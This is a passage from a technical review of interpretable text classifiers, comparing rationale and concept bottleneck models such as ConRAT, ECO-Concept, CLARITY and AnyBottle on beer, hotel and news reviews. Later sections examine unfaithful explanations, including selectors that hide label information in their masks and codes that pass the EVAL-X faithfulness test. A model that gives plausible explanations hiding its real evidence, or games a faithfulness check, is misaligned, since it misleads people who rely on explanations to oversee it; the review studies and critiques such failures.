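In a fair comparison of the designs, every model would select the same total number of words in the same number of separate excerpts and learn from the same teacher. For instance, the basic rationale model could select five blocks of 20 words and learn from the teacher's predictions as ConRAT does. The comparison would also train each model several times and test it on reviews that weren't used to make any choices about the models.

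The Amazon experiment, which used no teacher, comes closest to answering this question. ConRAT with one 30-word excerpt tied with the basic model at 75.5%, and the versions that kept two excerpts, up to 60 words in total, scored between 75.3% and 75.4%. Dividing the explanation into concepts therefore made almost no difference to accuracy. Antognini and Faltings give no full-text accuracy for these reviews, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost by selecting excerpts at all.

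### Accuracy and distinct concepts

Within ConRAT, training for distinct concepts seems to cost a little accuracy. The figures are for the version with five concepts and ten-word excerpts:

| Version | Overall accuracy | Reviews correct out of 994 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.64% | 891 |
| No overlap penalty | 91.05% | 905 |
| No diversity penalty | 90.85% | 903 |
| No selector | 89.74% | 892 |

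Without the overlap penalty, the model classified 14 more reviews correctly, although excerpts that can overlap probably cover fewer different words. This difference could be chance, but removing either penalty raised accuracy and lowered agreement with the annotations.

Antognini and Faltings think the gain comes from spurious correlations with the label. A less troubling possibility is that a model without the penalties selects several excerpts that give an overall verdict, such as "An absolutely fantastic beer", instead of excerpts about the color and the smell. Such verdicts are excellent evidence for an overall rating, so the prediction would rest on relevant words, but the explanation would be repetitive.

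Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the strength of the penalties. Antognini and Faltings tried values from 0.01 to 1, so their search didn't include turning the penalties off. If they had included zero, they might well have chosen it. Accuracy is also a poor guide for choosing the number of concepts. With ten-word excerpts, training 20 concepts instead of ten lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, but agreement with annotations fell by about a quarter.

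### Rating aspects that had no labels

ConRAT can also rate individual aspects. Each concept has its own class scores, so the scores for the concept matched to aroma can be used to predict the aroma rating. The table compares these predictions with those of the basic rationale model, which was trained on each aspect's own ratings.

| Excerpt length | Model | Appearance | Aroma | Palate | Taste | Average |
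|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ConRAT | 91.8% | 91.9% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| 5 | Lei and colleagues | 96.0% | 89.7% | 92.6% | 79.8% | 89.5% |
| 10 | ConRAT | 92.3% | 91.1% | 83.8% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| 10 | Lei and colleagues | 95.2% | 92.2% | 90.7% | 82.8% | 90.2% |
| 20 | ConRAT | 67.7% | 74.9% | 77.2% | 80.6% | 75.1% |
| 20 | Lei and colleagues | 96.1% | 92.2% | 94.4% | 87.0% | 92.4% |

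Antognini and Faltings describe ConRAT's results as competitive with the supervised models. This is true for five-word excerpts, where ConRAT does better on every aspect except appearance, and mostly true for ten-word excerpts. With 20-word excerpts, ConRAT is 17 points behind on average. It rates the aspects least accurately at this length, even though it finds them most reliably, as measured by how well its excerpts agree with the annotations.

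ConRAT's training may explain part of this, because the loss depends only on the sum of the concepts' contributions. If aroma adds 3 towards "positive" and palate subtracts 1, the sum of 2 still gives an 88% probability of a positive overall rating. But if the reviewer liked the palate too, the palate score is wrong, and training does little to correct it. Perhaps longer excerpts contain enough evidence for one or two concepts to determine the result, so training would barely constrain the scores for the others.

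General sentiment may account for much of ConRAT's high scores on short excerpts. The ratings for a beer are correlated, so a concept that detects only whether the reviewer liked the beer will often give the right answer for aroma or taste. Few of ConRAT's five-word excerpts for either aspect come from sentences about that aspect, which supports this explanation.

The balance between positive and negative ratings could have the same effect. If the 994 annotated reviews have the full beer collection's ratio of almost 13 positive ratings to 1 negative, a program that always answers "positive" would be right about 93% of the time. ConRAT's average of 92.6% with five-word excerpts would be slightly below that, and the accuracy of ConRAT and every rival on the overall rating would be below it too. Antognini and Faltings trained on balanced reviews and don't report how often the most common answer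 is right on the test reviews, so the table can't show how much any model learned about an aspect.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *A Variational Approach to Weakly Supervised Document-Level Multi-Aspect Sentiment Classification*, do report this baseline. They chose equal numbers of beer reviews with positive and negative overall ratings, and left out three-star ratings, which count as positive in ConRAT's data. Their scores are therefore not comparable with ConRAT's, but they show more clearly how much aspect labels improve accuracy. The table gives average accuracy over four beer aspects and seven hotel aspects.

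| Method | Sentiment labels | Beer | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | – | 67.3% | 62.4% |
| Copy the review's true overall label | overall | 65.7% | 70.4% |
| Neural network | overall | 64.9% | 70.6% |
| Word pairs | overall | 75.4% | 75.6% |
| Same neural network | 50 per aspect | 74.4% | 72.7% |
| Same neural network | all aspect labels | 86.4% | 83.3% |

Copying the overall label works on hotels but not on beer, where it does slightly worse than always predicting the same label. So correlated ratings alone don't guarantee high accuracy once the overall ratings are balanced. Training the same neural network on overall labels instead of aspect labels lowers its accuracy by 21 points on beer and 13 on hotels. This is the cleanest measure of the missing labels' effect, because only the labels change. The latent rating model of Wang and colleagues scored only 59.4%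 on beer and 69.5% on hotels.

Zeng and colleagues propose the word-pair method. A grammar parser extracts pairs such as "room" and "small" from "The room is small", and seed words assign each pair to an aspect. The model then predicts the opinion word from the aspect word and a hidden sentiment. Because "spacious" and "small" both describe rooms, the model needs the hidden sentiment to help predict which one the reviewer used. The review features come from a network trained on overall labels. This method recovers about half of the lost accuracy on beer reviews and two fifths on hotel reviews, but it requires seed words and hand-written extraction rules.

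In *Diversified Multiple Instance Learning for Document-Level Multi-Aspect Sentiment Classification*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2020) report that their model clearly outperforms earlier weakly supervised methods on the same two collections and performs comparably to a supervised method. In *Document-Level Supervision for Multi-Aspect Sentiment Analysis Without Fine-grained Labels*, Bhattacharjee and Gangadharaiah (2023) use a neural topic model that learns aspects and their sentiment from the overall label. They report a significant improvement over a strong baseline on two other benchmarks.

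A small number of aspect labels can produce higher accuracy than a large number of overall labels. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, the neural network reached 74.4% accuracy with 50 labelled beer reviews per aspect, plus about ten more for tuning. The same network reached 64.9% with overall labels on about 22,000 reviews.

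## What do pretrained language models change?

ConRAT starts with general-purpose word vectors but has to learn almost everything else about language from 50,000 beer reviews. A pretrained language model has already learned much of this from huge amounts of text. Some newer classifiers still learn their concepts from the class label but use a pretrained model to encode the text. Others use a large language model to propose or label the concepts. A third group chooses concepts from a large set of features that a separate network has found without labels. All of these classifiers are designed to avoid the concept labels that concept bottleneck models originally needed.

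### Why a concept bottleneck needs labels

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

The network $g$ turns the text $x$ into a short list of concept scores $\hat c$, and a simple classifier $f$, usually a linear one, predicts the label from those scores alone. For the tart beer, the scores and weights might look like this (the numbers are invented):

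| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution to "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good appearance | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Good aroma | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| Good taste | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| Good palate | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Constant | | | −2.20 |

The total is 1.61, which gives an 83% probability of "positive". A reader who thinks the model's taste score is wrong can change it from 0.9 to 0.1, which lowers the probability to 50%.

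De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, trace the name to Koh and colleagues, who in 2020 trained such models on data with concept annotations. A common version of the training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\ell(\hat y,y)+\lambda\sum_k\ell(\hat c_k,c_k)$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction and $c_k$ is the true value of concept $k$. The second term needs a label for every concept in every text, so four concepts and 50,000 reviews take 200,000 labels. Without it, the concept layer is just a narrow layer in an ordinary network. One score could hold the average of aroma and taste and another the difference between them, and the final classifier could adjust its weights to make exactly the same predictions. As Ranjbar and colleagues point out, concepts in text also tend to depend on the task and the context, which makes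 them hard to list in advance.

EDUCE, published a year before Koh and colleagues' paper, predicted the label from concept scores alone. Its concept classifier replaces the second term.

### ECO-Concept

ECO-Concept, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, also has a bottleneck and no concept labels. The pretrained model RoBERTa turns each word into a vector. Each of 20 concepts has a learned vector of its own, called a slot, which starts as random numbers. The model compares every slot with every word:

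$$A=\phi\left(\frac{(W_qC)(W_kX)^{\top}}{\sqrt D}\right)$$

$C$ contains the slots, $X$ contains the word vectors, $D$ is the number of entries in each vector, and $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices. The entry $A_{m,l}$ is the attention from concept $m$ to word $l$. The function $\phi$ is a sparse softmax across the concepts, so a larger share of a word for one concept leaves less for the others, and most words end up with only a few concepts.

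The Multi-Target Masker similarly divides words among aspects, but it has an extra option for irrelevant words, which ECO-Concept's formula lacks. If each word's shares in ECO-Concept add up to 1, as in an ordinary softmax, some slots have to take in irrelevant phrases like "bought it last week". This may be one reason some concepts never acquire a clear meaning.

ECO-Concept's classifier receives only each concept's total attention, $t_m=\sum_l A_{m,l}$. Suppose the aroma slot gives 0.3 to "funky", 0.9 to "tart" and 0.8 to "aroma". Its total is 2.0, and with a weight of 0.5 it adds 1.0 to the score for "positive". Different words with the same total would add the same amount. ECO-Concept, like EDUCE, therefore probably needs separate concepts for praise and criticism of the same aspect.

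Two further losses shape the concepts. For each concept $m$, the model takes the $k$ texts in a training batch in which that concept is strongest and computes a vector $u_m$ for each text, an average of its words weighted by attention. With $M$ concepts, and $\bar u_m$ for the mean of concept $m$'s vectors, the losses are

$$\mathcal L_{con}=\frac1M\sum_m\sum_{u_m,u'_m}\frac{\|u_m-u'_m\|^2}{k(k-1)},\qquad \mathcal L_{dist}=-\sum_{m,m'}\frac{\|\bar u_m-\bar u_{m'}\|^2}{k(k-1)}$$

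The consistency loss $\mathcal L_{con}$ is small when the passages selected for a concept are similar across texts. ConRAT's training doesn't make this comparison. The distinctiveness loss $\mathcal L_{dist}$ falls as the concepts' averages move apart. Sun and colleagues list the multipliers for these losses as 0.1 and −0.01. The distinctiveness formula already has a minus sign, and a second would pull the concepts together, so one of the two signs is probably a misprint.

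### Feedback from a language model

Some concepts remain ambiguous after this training, so Sun and colleagues add a second stage. GPT-4o receives ten texts where a concept is strongest, along with the attention on each word. It either summarises the concept in at most ten words or reports that it found no relation. GPT-4o-mini then receives the summary and marks each word in 100 other texts as related to the concept (1) or unrelated (0). If the concept is easy to understand, these marks should resemble the model's own attention.

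Suppose GPT-4o summarises a concept as "smell of the beer":

| Word | Attention | Mark | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "funky" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| "tart" | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| "aroma" | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| "fantastic" | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |

The squared differences add up to 0.70, mostly because of "fantastic". Training reduces the total, mainly by lowering the concept's attention to that word. The comprehensibility loss averages these sums over the marked texts and multiplies each concept's average by its importance, so training corrects important concepts most. A concept's importance is its mean total attention times the sum of its absolute classifier weights. If GPT-4o found no relation, all the marks are 0, and training reduces the concept's attention everywhere.

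GPT-4o then summarises the concepts again. The procedure freezes any concept whose meaning has stayed the same and repeats the marking for the rest. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, it finished within three rounds. The feedback made training about 22% more expensive than COCKATIEL's, but the trained classifier runs without GPT-4o.

### Accuracy without concept labels

The other methods in the comparison differ in what they count as a concept. SelfExplain uses phrases from the grammatical parse of a text, such as "funky and tart aroma", so each concept is a single piece of text. ProtoTEx learns vectors called prototypes, each of which stands for a cluster of training examples, and classifies a new text by its distance from them. COCKATIEL splits the last layer of a trained classifier into a few factors with no negative values and treats each one as a concept. ConceptSHAP also works on a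 trained classifier and looks for a set of concepts complete enough to account for its predictions.

For beer, the models learned to predict whether the overall rating was above 3. Sun and colleagues gave the concept bottleneck model the four other ratings as concept labels. CEBaB is a collection of restaurant reviews with labels for food, service, ambience and noise. All the concept models in the table use RoBERTa to read the text.

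| Model | Beer | CEBaB | Film reviews (IMDB) | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 88.2% | 68.2% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| Concept bottleneck with concept labels | 88.3% | 66.9% | – | – |
| SelfExplain | 87.3% | 68.3% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| ProtoTEx | 87.7% | 61.0% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| ECO-Concept | 88.5% | 69.7% | 93.7% | 94.1% |

ECO-Concept's lead over RoBERTa is no larger than the effect of tuning, though even a tie is a good result for a model that predicts from 20 numbers. With slightly different multipliers for its losses, ECO-Concept scored 88.2% or 88.3% on the beer data and between 67.7% and 68.6% on CEBaB.

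The beer column also includes models with and without aspect labels, on the same task and encoder. The labels seem to make almost no difference to the overall prediction. But the concept bottleneck model has to predict through its concept scores, which may cancel out any accuracy it gains from the labels.

### How clear the concepts are

Sun and colleagues measured clarity by the share of concepts with an identifiable meaning and by an intruder test, in which people saw four highlighted examples and tried to pick the one from a different concept. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

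| Method | Clear meaning, beer | Clear meaning, IMDB | Intruder found, beer | Intruder found, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCKATIEL | 55% | 35% | 63.3% | 83.3% |
| ConceptSHAP | 35% | 40% | 48.3% | 63.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 20% | 25% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 85% | 65% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

On beer reviews, 17 of ECO-Concept's 20 concepts had a clear meaning, and on film reviews, 13 of 20 did. ECO-Concept scored lower than another method on this measure only on real and fake news from Twitter, where 60% of its concepts were clear, compared with 80% of ConceptSHAP's. But only 30% of ConceptSHAP's concepts on that dataset were distinct from one another, compared with 60% of ECO-Concept's.

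The clarity scores favor ECO-Concept because Sun and colleagues interpreted the other methods' concepts with the same summary prompt they had used in training ECO-Concept. Only ECO-Concept could adapt to that prompt during training.

The ablation table helps to estimate the size of this advantage, because the complete model in it appears not to have received feedback yet. At that point 70% of its beer concepts and 60% of its film concepts were clear, so the feedback clarified about three concepts on beer and one on film reviews. Before the feedback, ECO-Concept was level with COCKATIEL on AGNews but already ahead on the other two collections, so training to satisfy the judge can't explain its whole lead.

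More training without the feedback sometimes made the concepts worse. Sun and colleagues suggest that passages with different meanings can have similar vectors, and then losses that compare only vectors can't separate them. Concepts again got worse without a drop in accuracy. Removing the distinctiveness loss reduced the share of distinct beer concepts from 65% to 50%, while accuracy stayed at 88.5%.

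The intruder test is stronger evidence because people took it. ECO-Concept had the highest score on all seven collections, averaging 81% to COCKATIEL's 73%. Each collection seems to have had 60 answers per method, three for each concept, so the 12-point lead over COCKATIEL on beer is a difference of seven answers. The test measures whether a concept's examples belong together, which they can do without matching an aspect. The place names and agency credits that EDUCE grouped into one concept would probably pass it too.

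Sun and colleagues also asked people to rate their agreement with the language models' output on a scale from 1 to 5. The beer summaries scored 4.21 and the marked words 4.24. The participants saw the proposed answer before rating it, which makes agreement easier than if they had marked the words themselves. They came from an online survey platform and may have known as little about beer as the crowd workers McAuley and colleagues had to replace.

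### Predicting what the model will say

In a *forward simulation* test, people try to predict a model's output from its explanation. Sun and colleagues ran one with 20 beer reviews and 20 news stories. Participants first classified the texts unaided, then saw one method's explanations.

| Explanation | Beer | AGNews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
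| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

The percentages suggest that each method received 60 answers. If so, ECO-Concept and COCKATIEL differ by only one answer on beer. ProtoTEx's 95% is also surprising, since only a fifth of its beer concepts had a clear meaning. The explanations included each concept's contribution to the classes, so participants could probably work out the prediction without understanding the concepts. Participants were slightly less confident in their beer answers with ECO-Concept's explanations (4.45 out of 5) than with no explanations (4.52).

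Small changes to a text mostly left ECO-Concept's explanations intact. Sun and colleagues took 100 texts from each collection, replaced 5% of the words with rarer synonyms or misspellings, and compared the ranking of the main concepts before and after. For the beer collection, the rank correlation was 0.93 for the top three concepts and 0.83 for the top five.

These tests don't show whether ECO-Concept finds aspects better than ConRAT does. Sun and colleagues didn't include ConRAT among the baselines or report precision or recall against the annotated beer sentences.

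### CLARITY joins a rationale to a concept layer

An ordinary concept bottleneck doesn't show which words produced a score. CLARITY, the model introduced in *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), first selects about 20% of the words as a rationale. It then converts them into concept values between 0 and 1 and predicts the class from these values. It uses 50 concepts for short film-review sentences and 200 for DBpedia. An optional connection also passes the encoder's raw output to the classifier, and when it is on, the prediction no longer depends on the concepts alone.

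The paper describes the concepts as interpretable by humans, but nothing in the training loss refers to a human concept. Its four terms are

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_{cls}\mathcal L_{cls}+\lambda_{cont}\mathcal L_{contiguity}+\lambda_{div}\mathcal L_{diversity}+\lambda_{sparse}\mathcal L_{sparsity}$$

CLARITY's training loss combines the error on the class label with penalties for gaps in the rationale, similar weights for different concepts, and rationales or concept lists that are too long, so it learns its concepts from one label per text. It can optionally use outside knowledge of aspects. For restaurant reviews, Bailleux and colleagues added prompts such as "Focus on food quality:" before the text, and accuracy on CEBaB rose from 78.1% to 80.8%. Giving more attention to typical restaurant words as well raised it to 82.2%.

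Even without these additions, CLARITY predicts about as well as the encoder it uses. With BERT it scored 90.8% on AGNews and 79.1% on CEBaB, while BERT alone scored 91.0% and 78.9%. (Sun and colleagues' version of the CEBaB task is harder, and BERT reached only 64.0% on it.)

The concepts are much less convincing. One had an average activation of 0.87 to 0.88 for food, service, ambience and noise, which suggests that it detects general sentiment. The ten most used concepts were active in exactly the same 20 examples, so a reader learns no more from all ten than from one. The diversity penalty doesn't prevent this, because it compares the concepts' weights, and concepts with very different weights can be active in the same texts.

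Bailleux and colleagues also changed individual concept values in five reviews. Whichever of the main concepts they changed, the probability of "positive" stayed close to 100% in four reviews and was close to zero in the fifth. They interpret the fifth result as a complete reversal of the prediction, but a review that was negative to begin with would give the same result. They conclude that the concepts may work more like a group of voters than like separate meanings. Evidently, a pretrained encoder and a diversity penalty were not enough to make CLARITY separate food from service.

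### Concepts from a large language model

A language model can define the concepts when the class label doesn't. The *text bottleneck model*, which Ludan and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a concept bottleneck model in which GPT-4 replaces the human annotators. GPT-4 proposes the concepts and rates every text on each of them. For beer reviews, it might propose "quality of the aroma" and rate the tart beer highly on it. A linear classifier then learns to predict the label from the ratings. According to Stammer and colleagues, the method finds further concepts by showing the language model examples that the classifier got wrong.

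Sun and colleagues object that GPT-4 is opaque. A reader can see that it rated the aroma highly but not how it arrived at that rating. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratings are also expensive, because the method needs several GPT-4 queries for every text, which restricted it to samples of 250 texts. The paper's model, CB-LLM, labels concepts without these queries and can learn from more than 500,000 texts.

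*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) explains that CB-LLM uses a text embedding model to convert concepts and texts into vectors, so that the similarity between a text's vector and a concept's vector can serve as a concept score. Similarity may be a cruder measure than a rating. For instance, "a faint, stale aroma" could be close to "pleasant aroma" because both are about smell.

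Later work tries to make the language model's contribution more reliable. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* deals with hate speech and replies that oppose it. It uses simple adjectives as concepts, where earlier methods used short free-text descriptions, on the grounds that a language model can judge well whether an adjective fits a text. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses the mistakes language models make when they label concepts. It estimates how uncertain each label is and takes the estimate into account when training the bottleneck.

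*Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) replaces the flat list of concepts used in most bottlenecks with a graph in which some concepts depend on others. A language model arranges the graph, and a small predictor learns each concept. When the final answer is wrong, a developer can trace the error to a particular concept and collect more training examples for it.

All these methods can still start from a poor list of concepts. De Santis and colleagues argue that concepts chosen in advance may not predict the label well, or that a model may be unable to learn them from the available data. A language model's list of concepts for beer would probably include aroma and taste, but it might not include bottle size, even if a classifier relied on it.

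### Choosing from features found without labels

De Santis and colleagues look for concepts inside a trained network. Like AnyBottle, they use a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the network's internal activity $a$ from a long list of features $h$:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E^{\top}(a-b_D)+b_E\big),\qquad \hat a=W_D^{\top}h+b_D$$

The matrices $W_E$, $W_D$ and the vectors $b_E$, $b_D$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The training loss is the reconstruction error $\|a-\hat a\|^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the features, so that only a few are active for any input. Ideally, each feature then responds to one recognisable thing. This step requires no class or concept labels.

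De Santis and colleagues run their experiments on images. GPT-4.1 names each feature after comparing ten images that activate it with ten that don't. It then labels up to 1,000 images for each named concept, and the researchers train an ordinary concept bottleneck on these labels. They don't use the features directly, because a name is only a hypothesis about what a feature responds to.

AnyBottle (Stammer and colleagues, 2026) does use the features directly, and it works on text. Its main version extracts them from the language model Gemma-2-2B with a sparse autoencoder that has 64,512 features and was trained on 400 million tokens of general text. Stammer and colleagues then fine-tune the autoencoder for each task to preserve the predictions of AnyBottle's teacher model.

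To choose a concept, AnyBottle first fits the teacher's outputs $Y_T$ as well as it can with the concepts chosen so far. The part it can't fit is the residual $R$. For each remaining candidate $j$, with activations $c_j$ across all the training texts, it computes

$$s_j=\frac{\|c_j^{\top}R\|}{\|c_j\|}$$

and adds the candidate with the highest score. Suppose the residuals for the class Sports are 0.6, −0.5, 0.1 and 0 in four stories. A feature that is active only in the first story scores 0.6. One that is equally active in all four scores 0.2/2, or 0.1, because its errors largely cancel out. AnyBottle considers only features that are active on words the teacher relies on and the current concepts miss.

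To test whether the concepts are understandable, Stammer and colleagues had a language model describe each one in a sentence, then predict from that sentence how strongly the concept responds to other texts. The description score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses. ECO-Concept uses a similar procedure as a training signal, whereas AnyBottle uses it only as a test. The table gives the scores for both of AnyBottle's teachers, the trained classifier and the one that uses Gemma-3-1B-it without further training.

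| Dataset and teacher | Concepts | Accuracy | Description score | Score for a sample of all active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, trained | 94 | 90.4% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| PubMed-20k, trained | 100 | 76.0% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| AGNews, untrained | 30 | 70.5% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| PubMed-20k, untrained | 23 | 43.8% | 0.15 | 0.09 |

With a trained teacher, the chosen concepts are easier to describe than the average feature. But a correlation of 0.47 means the descriptions account for only about 22% of the variation in the concepts' responses. With the untrained teacher, the descriptions predict almost none of it.

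The final classifier trains on concept lists of different lengths, each starting with the concepts AnyBottle chose first, so it can stop early on easy texts. To reach 90% of its full accuracy, it needs the first 63 of 94 concepts on AGNews and the first 47 of 100 on PubMed-20k.

Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that their method selects concepts that agree with the teacher, even if they are incorrect. If the teacher classifies articles as world news by their datelines, AnyBottle may well add a concept for datelines. It can also select only from concepts that the autoencoder found.

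Sparse autoencoders can help people inspect a text classifier even if the classifier doesn't use their features to make predictions. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) uses them to extract influential concepts from language models that classify text. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, present SAEfarer, a tool for browsing such features. In a news classifier, for example, it shows a feature that activates on sports statistics. A user can read the passages that activate the feature, type in a new text to test it, and see how the predicted probability of each class varies with the feature's strength.

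### Do these models still learn from one label?

In the narrow sense, most of them do, because people supply only one label for each training text. But the models also receive information about concepts from other sources:

| Model | Other sources of information about concepts |
|---|---|
| ConRAT | general word vectors |
| CLARITY | a pretrained encoder, and optional prompts that name the aspects |
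| ECO-Concept | RoBERTa, summaries by GPT-4o, words marked by GPT-4o-mini |
| Text bottleneck models | concepts and ratings from GPT-4 |
| AnyBottle | Gemma and a sparse autoencoder trained on general text |

ECO-Concept gets substantial extra information from GPT-4o-mini, which can mark words in up to 2,000 texts per round (100 for each of 20 concepts). That is about twice the number of annotated beer reviews that researchers use for testing. Although papers call ECO-Concept unsupervised, it has by that measure more detailed supervision than the supervised rationale models, which are trained without marked words.

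The marks differ from human annotations of a fixed list of aspects because they follow GPT-4o's interpretation of the model's own concept. If a concept mixes smell with general praise and GPT-4o summarises it as "smell of the beer", the marks push the concept towards an aspect GPT-4o has already learned. The language model has even more influence in a text bottleneck model. It supplies both the concepts and the ratings, while the class label determines the concepts' weights and which mistakes prompt a search for new concepts.

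Language models now do part of the annotators' work, so the quality of the concepts depends on how well the models' training data covers the subject. The training data of a model like GPT-4o probably includes a lot about beer, hotels and films, but it may include too little about specialised subjects.

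## Do the concepts show what the model used?

An explanation can consist of the words people would choose and still misrepresent the model. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) invent a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose a model has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews. It predicts "negative" because of that word but highlights only "disappointed". Most readers would accept this explanation, although changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive.

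A faithful explanation can also look wrong. If a beer classifier relies on bottle sizes, a faithful explanation has to include "12 ounce bottle", and it will score badly against the annotations. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested separately from agreement with the annotations.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against training models to give convincing explanations, because such explanations persuade people of wrong predictions as well as right ones. ECO-Concept's feedback stage is close to this, since it pushes the model's attention towards words that a language model marked. But ECO-Concept computes its concept scores from the same attention, so the feedback changes how the model predicts as well as what it displays.

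### What the design guarantees

EDUCE's final classifier receives only presence scores, and ConRAT's predictor receives only excerpts. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, researchers usually accept a highlight as faithful if the predictor provably had no other input. But the network that selects the excerpts reads the whole text, and its choice of excerpts can itself carry information about the label.

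Suppose half of all beer reviews are positive, and every review contains both "a smell of hops" and "some malt in the aroma". Neither phrase helps to predict the rating. But the generator also reads the rest of the review, including words like "fantastic" and "undrinkable". It selects the hops phrase in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, and the malt phrase in the others. The predictor can then rely on the choice:

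$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{hops selected})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9$$

The predictor is right 90% of the time, and every selected word comes from a passage about aroma, so precision is 100%. The explanation would lead a reader to think that a smell of hops makes a good rating likely. The real evidence was a word like "fantastic", which the explanation leaves out.

ECO-Concept offers a weaker guarantee than ConRAT. It highlights the words that receive attention, but RoBERTa's vector for a word also reflects the words around it. The attention to "aroma" can therefore depend on a verdict several sentences away, even if that verdict isn't highlighted.

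### Signs of hidden codes in rationale models

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for such codes by training a separate network to predict a rationale model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. They tested the models from Lei et al. and Bastings et al., as well as FRESH, which trains its selector and predictor separately.

| Model | AGNews | IMDB film reviews | Stanford film-review sentences |
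|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Lei and colleagues | 41.4% | 69.1% | 59.7% |
| Bastings and colleagues | 42.4% | – | 62.8% |
| FRESH | 35.4% | 54.2% | 52.2% |

The masks of all three models carried some information about the decision, and FRESH's carried the least. In a second test, the network received only the length of the highlighted text and counts of capital letters and punctuation marks. On IMDB, it predicted the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% when it used the same counts from the full text.

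Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these results don't prove that the predictor uses the signal. For example, if enthusiastic reviewers tend to put their praise at the end, a mask near the end will be associated with a positive prediction even if the predictor uses only the words.

Pretrained encoders seem to make the problem worse. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* counts a rationale as a failure if the prediction is correct, the rationale overlaps little with the annotated words, and much of it is filler, meaning punctuation or words like "the" and "of". With BERT, the rationales for 47.7% of the test reviews failed when the minimum share of filler was 30%, and 12.4% failed when it was 50%. The 30% threshold is low because ordinary English contains a lot of filler. Failures were significantly rarer with a recurrent network. The paper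 attributes the difference to BERT's last layers, which give all the words in a text similar vectors and so make it hard for the generator to tell useful words from filler.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* describes an experiment in which the generator learned only to select about 10% of each review, with no incentive to help with the prediction. A predictor trained on these fragments still gave the right aroma label about 95% of the time, while a classifier trained on full reviews was right only about 58% of the time on the same fragments. The paper concludes that the predictor had learned meaningless patterns. But the 95% is for the training reviews, and the predictor did much worse on new ones, so it may have memorized the fragments. The full-text classifier had never seen fragments, which probably lowered its score.

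### Attempts to prevent the codes

Besides the complement predictor of Yu and colleagues, several methods are designed to make a code unreliable or useless. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) adds noise to the selected text, which should disrupt a code that depends on a comma or a full stop. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* reports that, with about 10% of the words selected, this method's F1 was higher than the basic model's for appearance (56.2 compared with 48.8) but lower for palate (46.2 compared with 58.7).

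*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to training the selector and the predictor together. Its method, REAL-X, trains a predictor to estimate the label from any subset of the input. In the beer example, the hops phrase would appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, so this predictor would give a probability of 50% and the code would fail. A related method, EVAL-X, uses such a predictor to test the explanations of other models.

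*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that a code can pass the EVAL-X test. One way is to choose a label first, then select words generally associated with it. EVAL-X missed this for explanations of 10 to 100 tokens. Another way is to train four models to approximate the EVAL-X predictor and combine their choices by majority vote. EVAL-X missed this for explanations of 50 tokens or more. A general predictor can't expose these codes because the selected words do suggest the label, as "disappointed" does in the film review.

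The remedy in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* adds an *attacker*, a network that selects words from a negative review to make the predictor answer "positive", and words from a positive review to make it answer "negative". If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can succeed by selecting a full stop from a negative one. These attacks succeeded very often against the basic model. Some may have used real evidence, because a negative review can contain praise.

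To remove the code, training pushes the predictor to give both classes a probability of 50% on whatever the attacker selects. The attacks then succeeded only about half the time, as intended. Agreement with the annotations also improved. With about 10% of the words selected, F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 for appearance, from 63.7 to 66.6 for aroma and from 58.7 to 62.0 for palate. All the text experiments used a single random seed, but F1 rose in all nine beer settings.

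Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order of the two steps. A classifier first makes a prediction from the full text, and a selector then looks for words that lead the same classifier to the same prediction. The selection can't influence the original prediction, so it can't encode that prediction. But the original prediction may have depended on other words. "Disappointed" on its own would probably lead the classifier to predict "negative", so it would pass the check even if "Iran" had determined the original prediction. The method guarantees that the selected words support the prediction but, unlike ConRAT, doesn't guarantee that the rest of the text never reached the predictor.

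### How much information concept scores can carry

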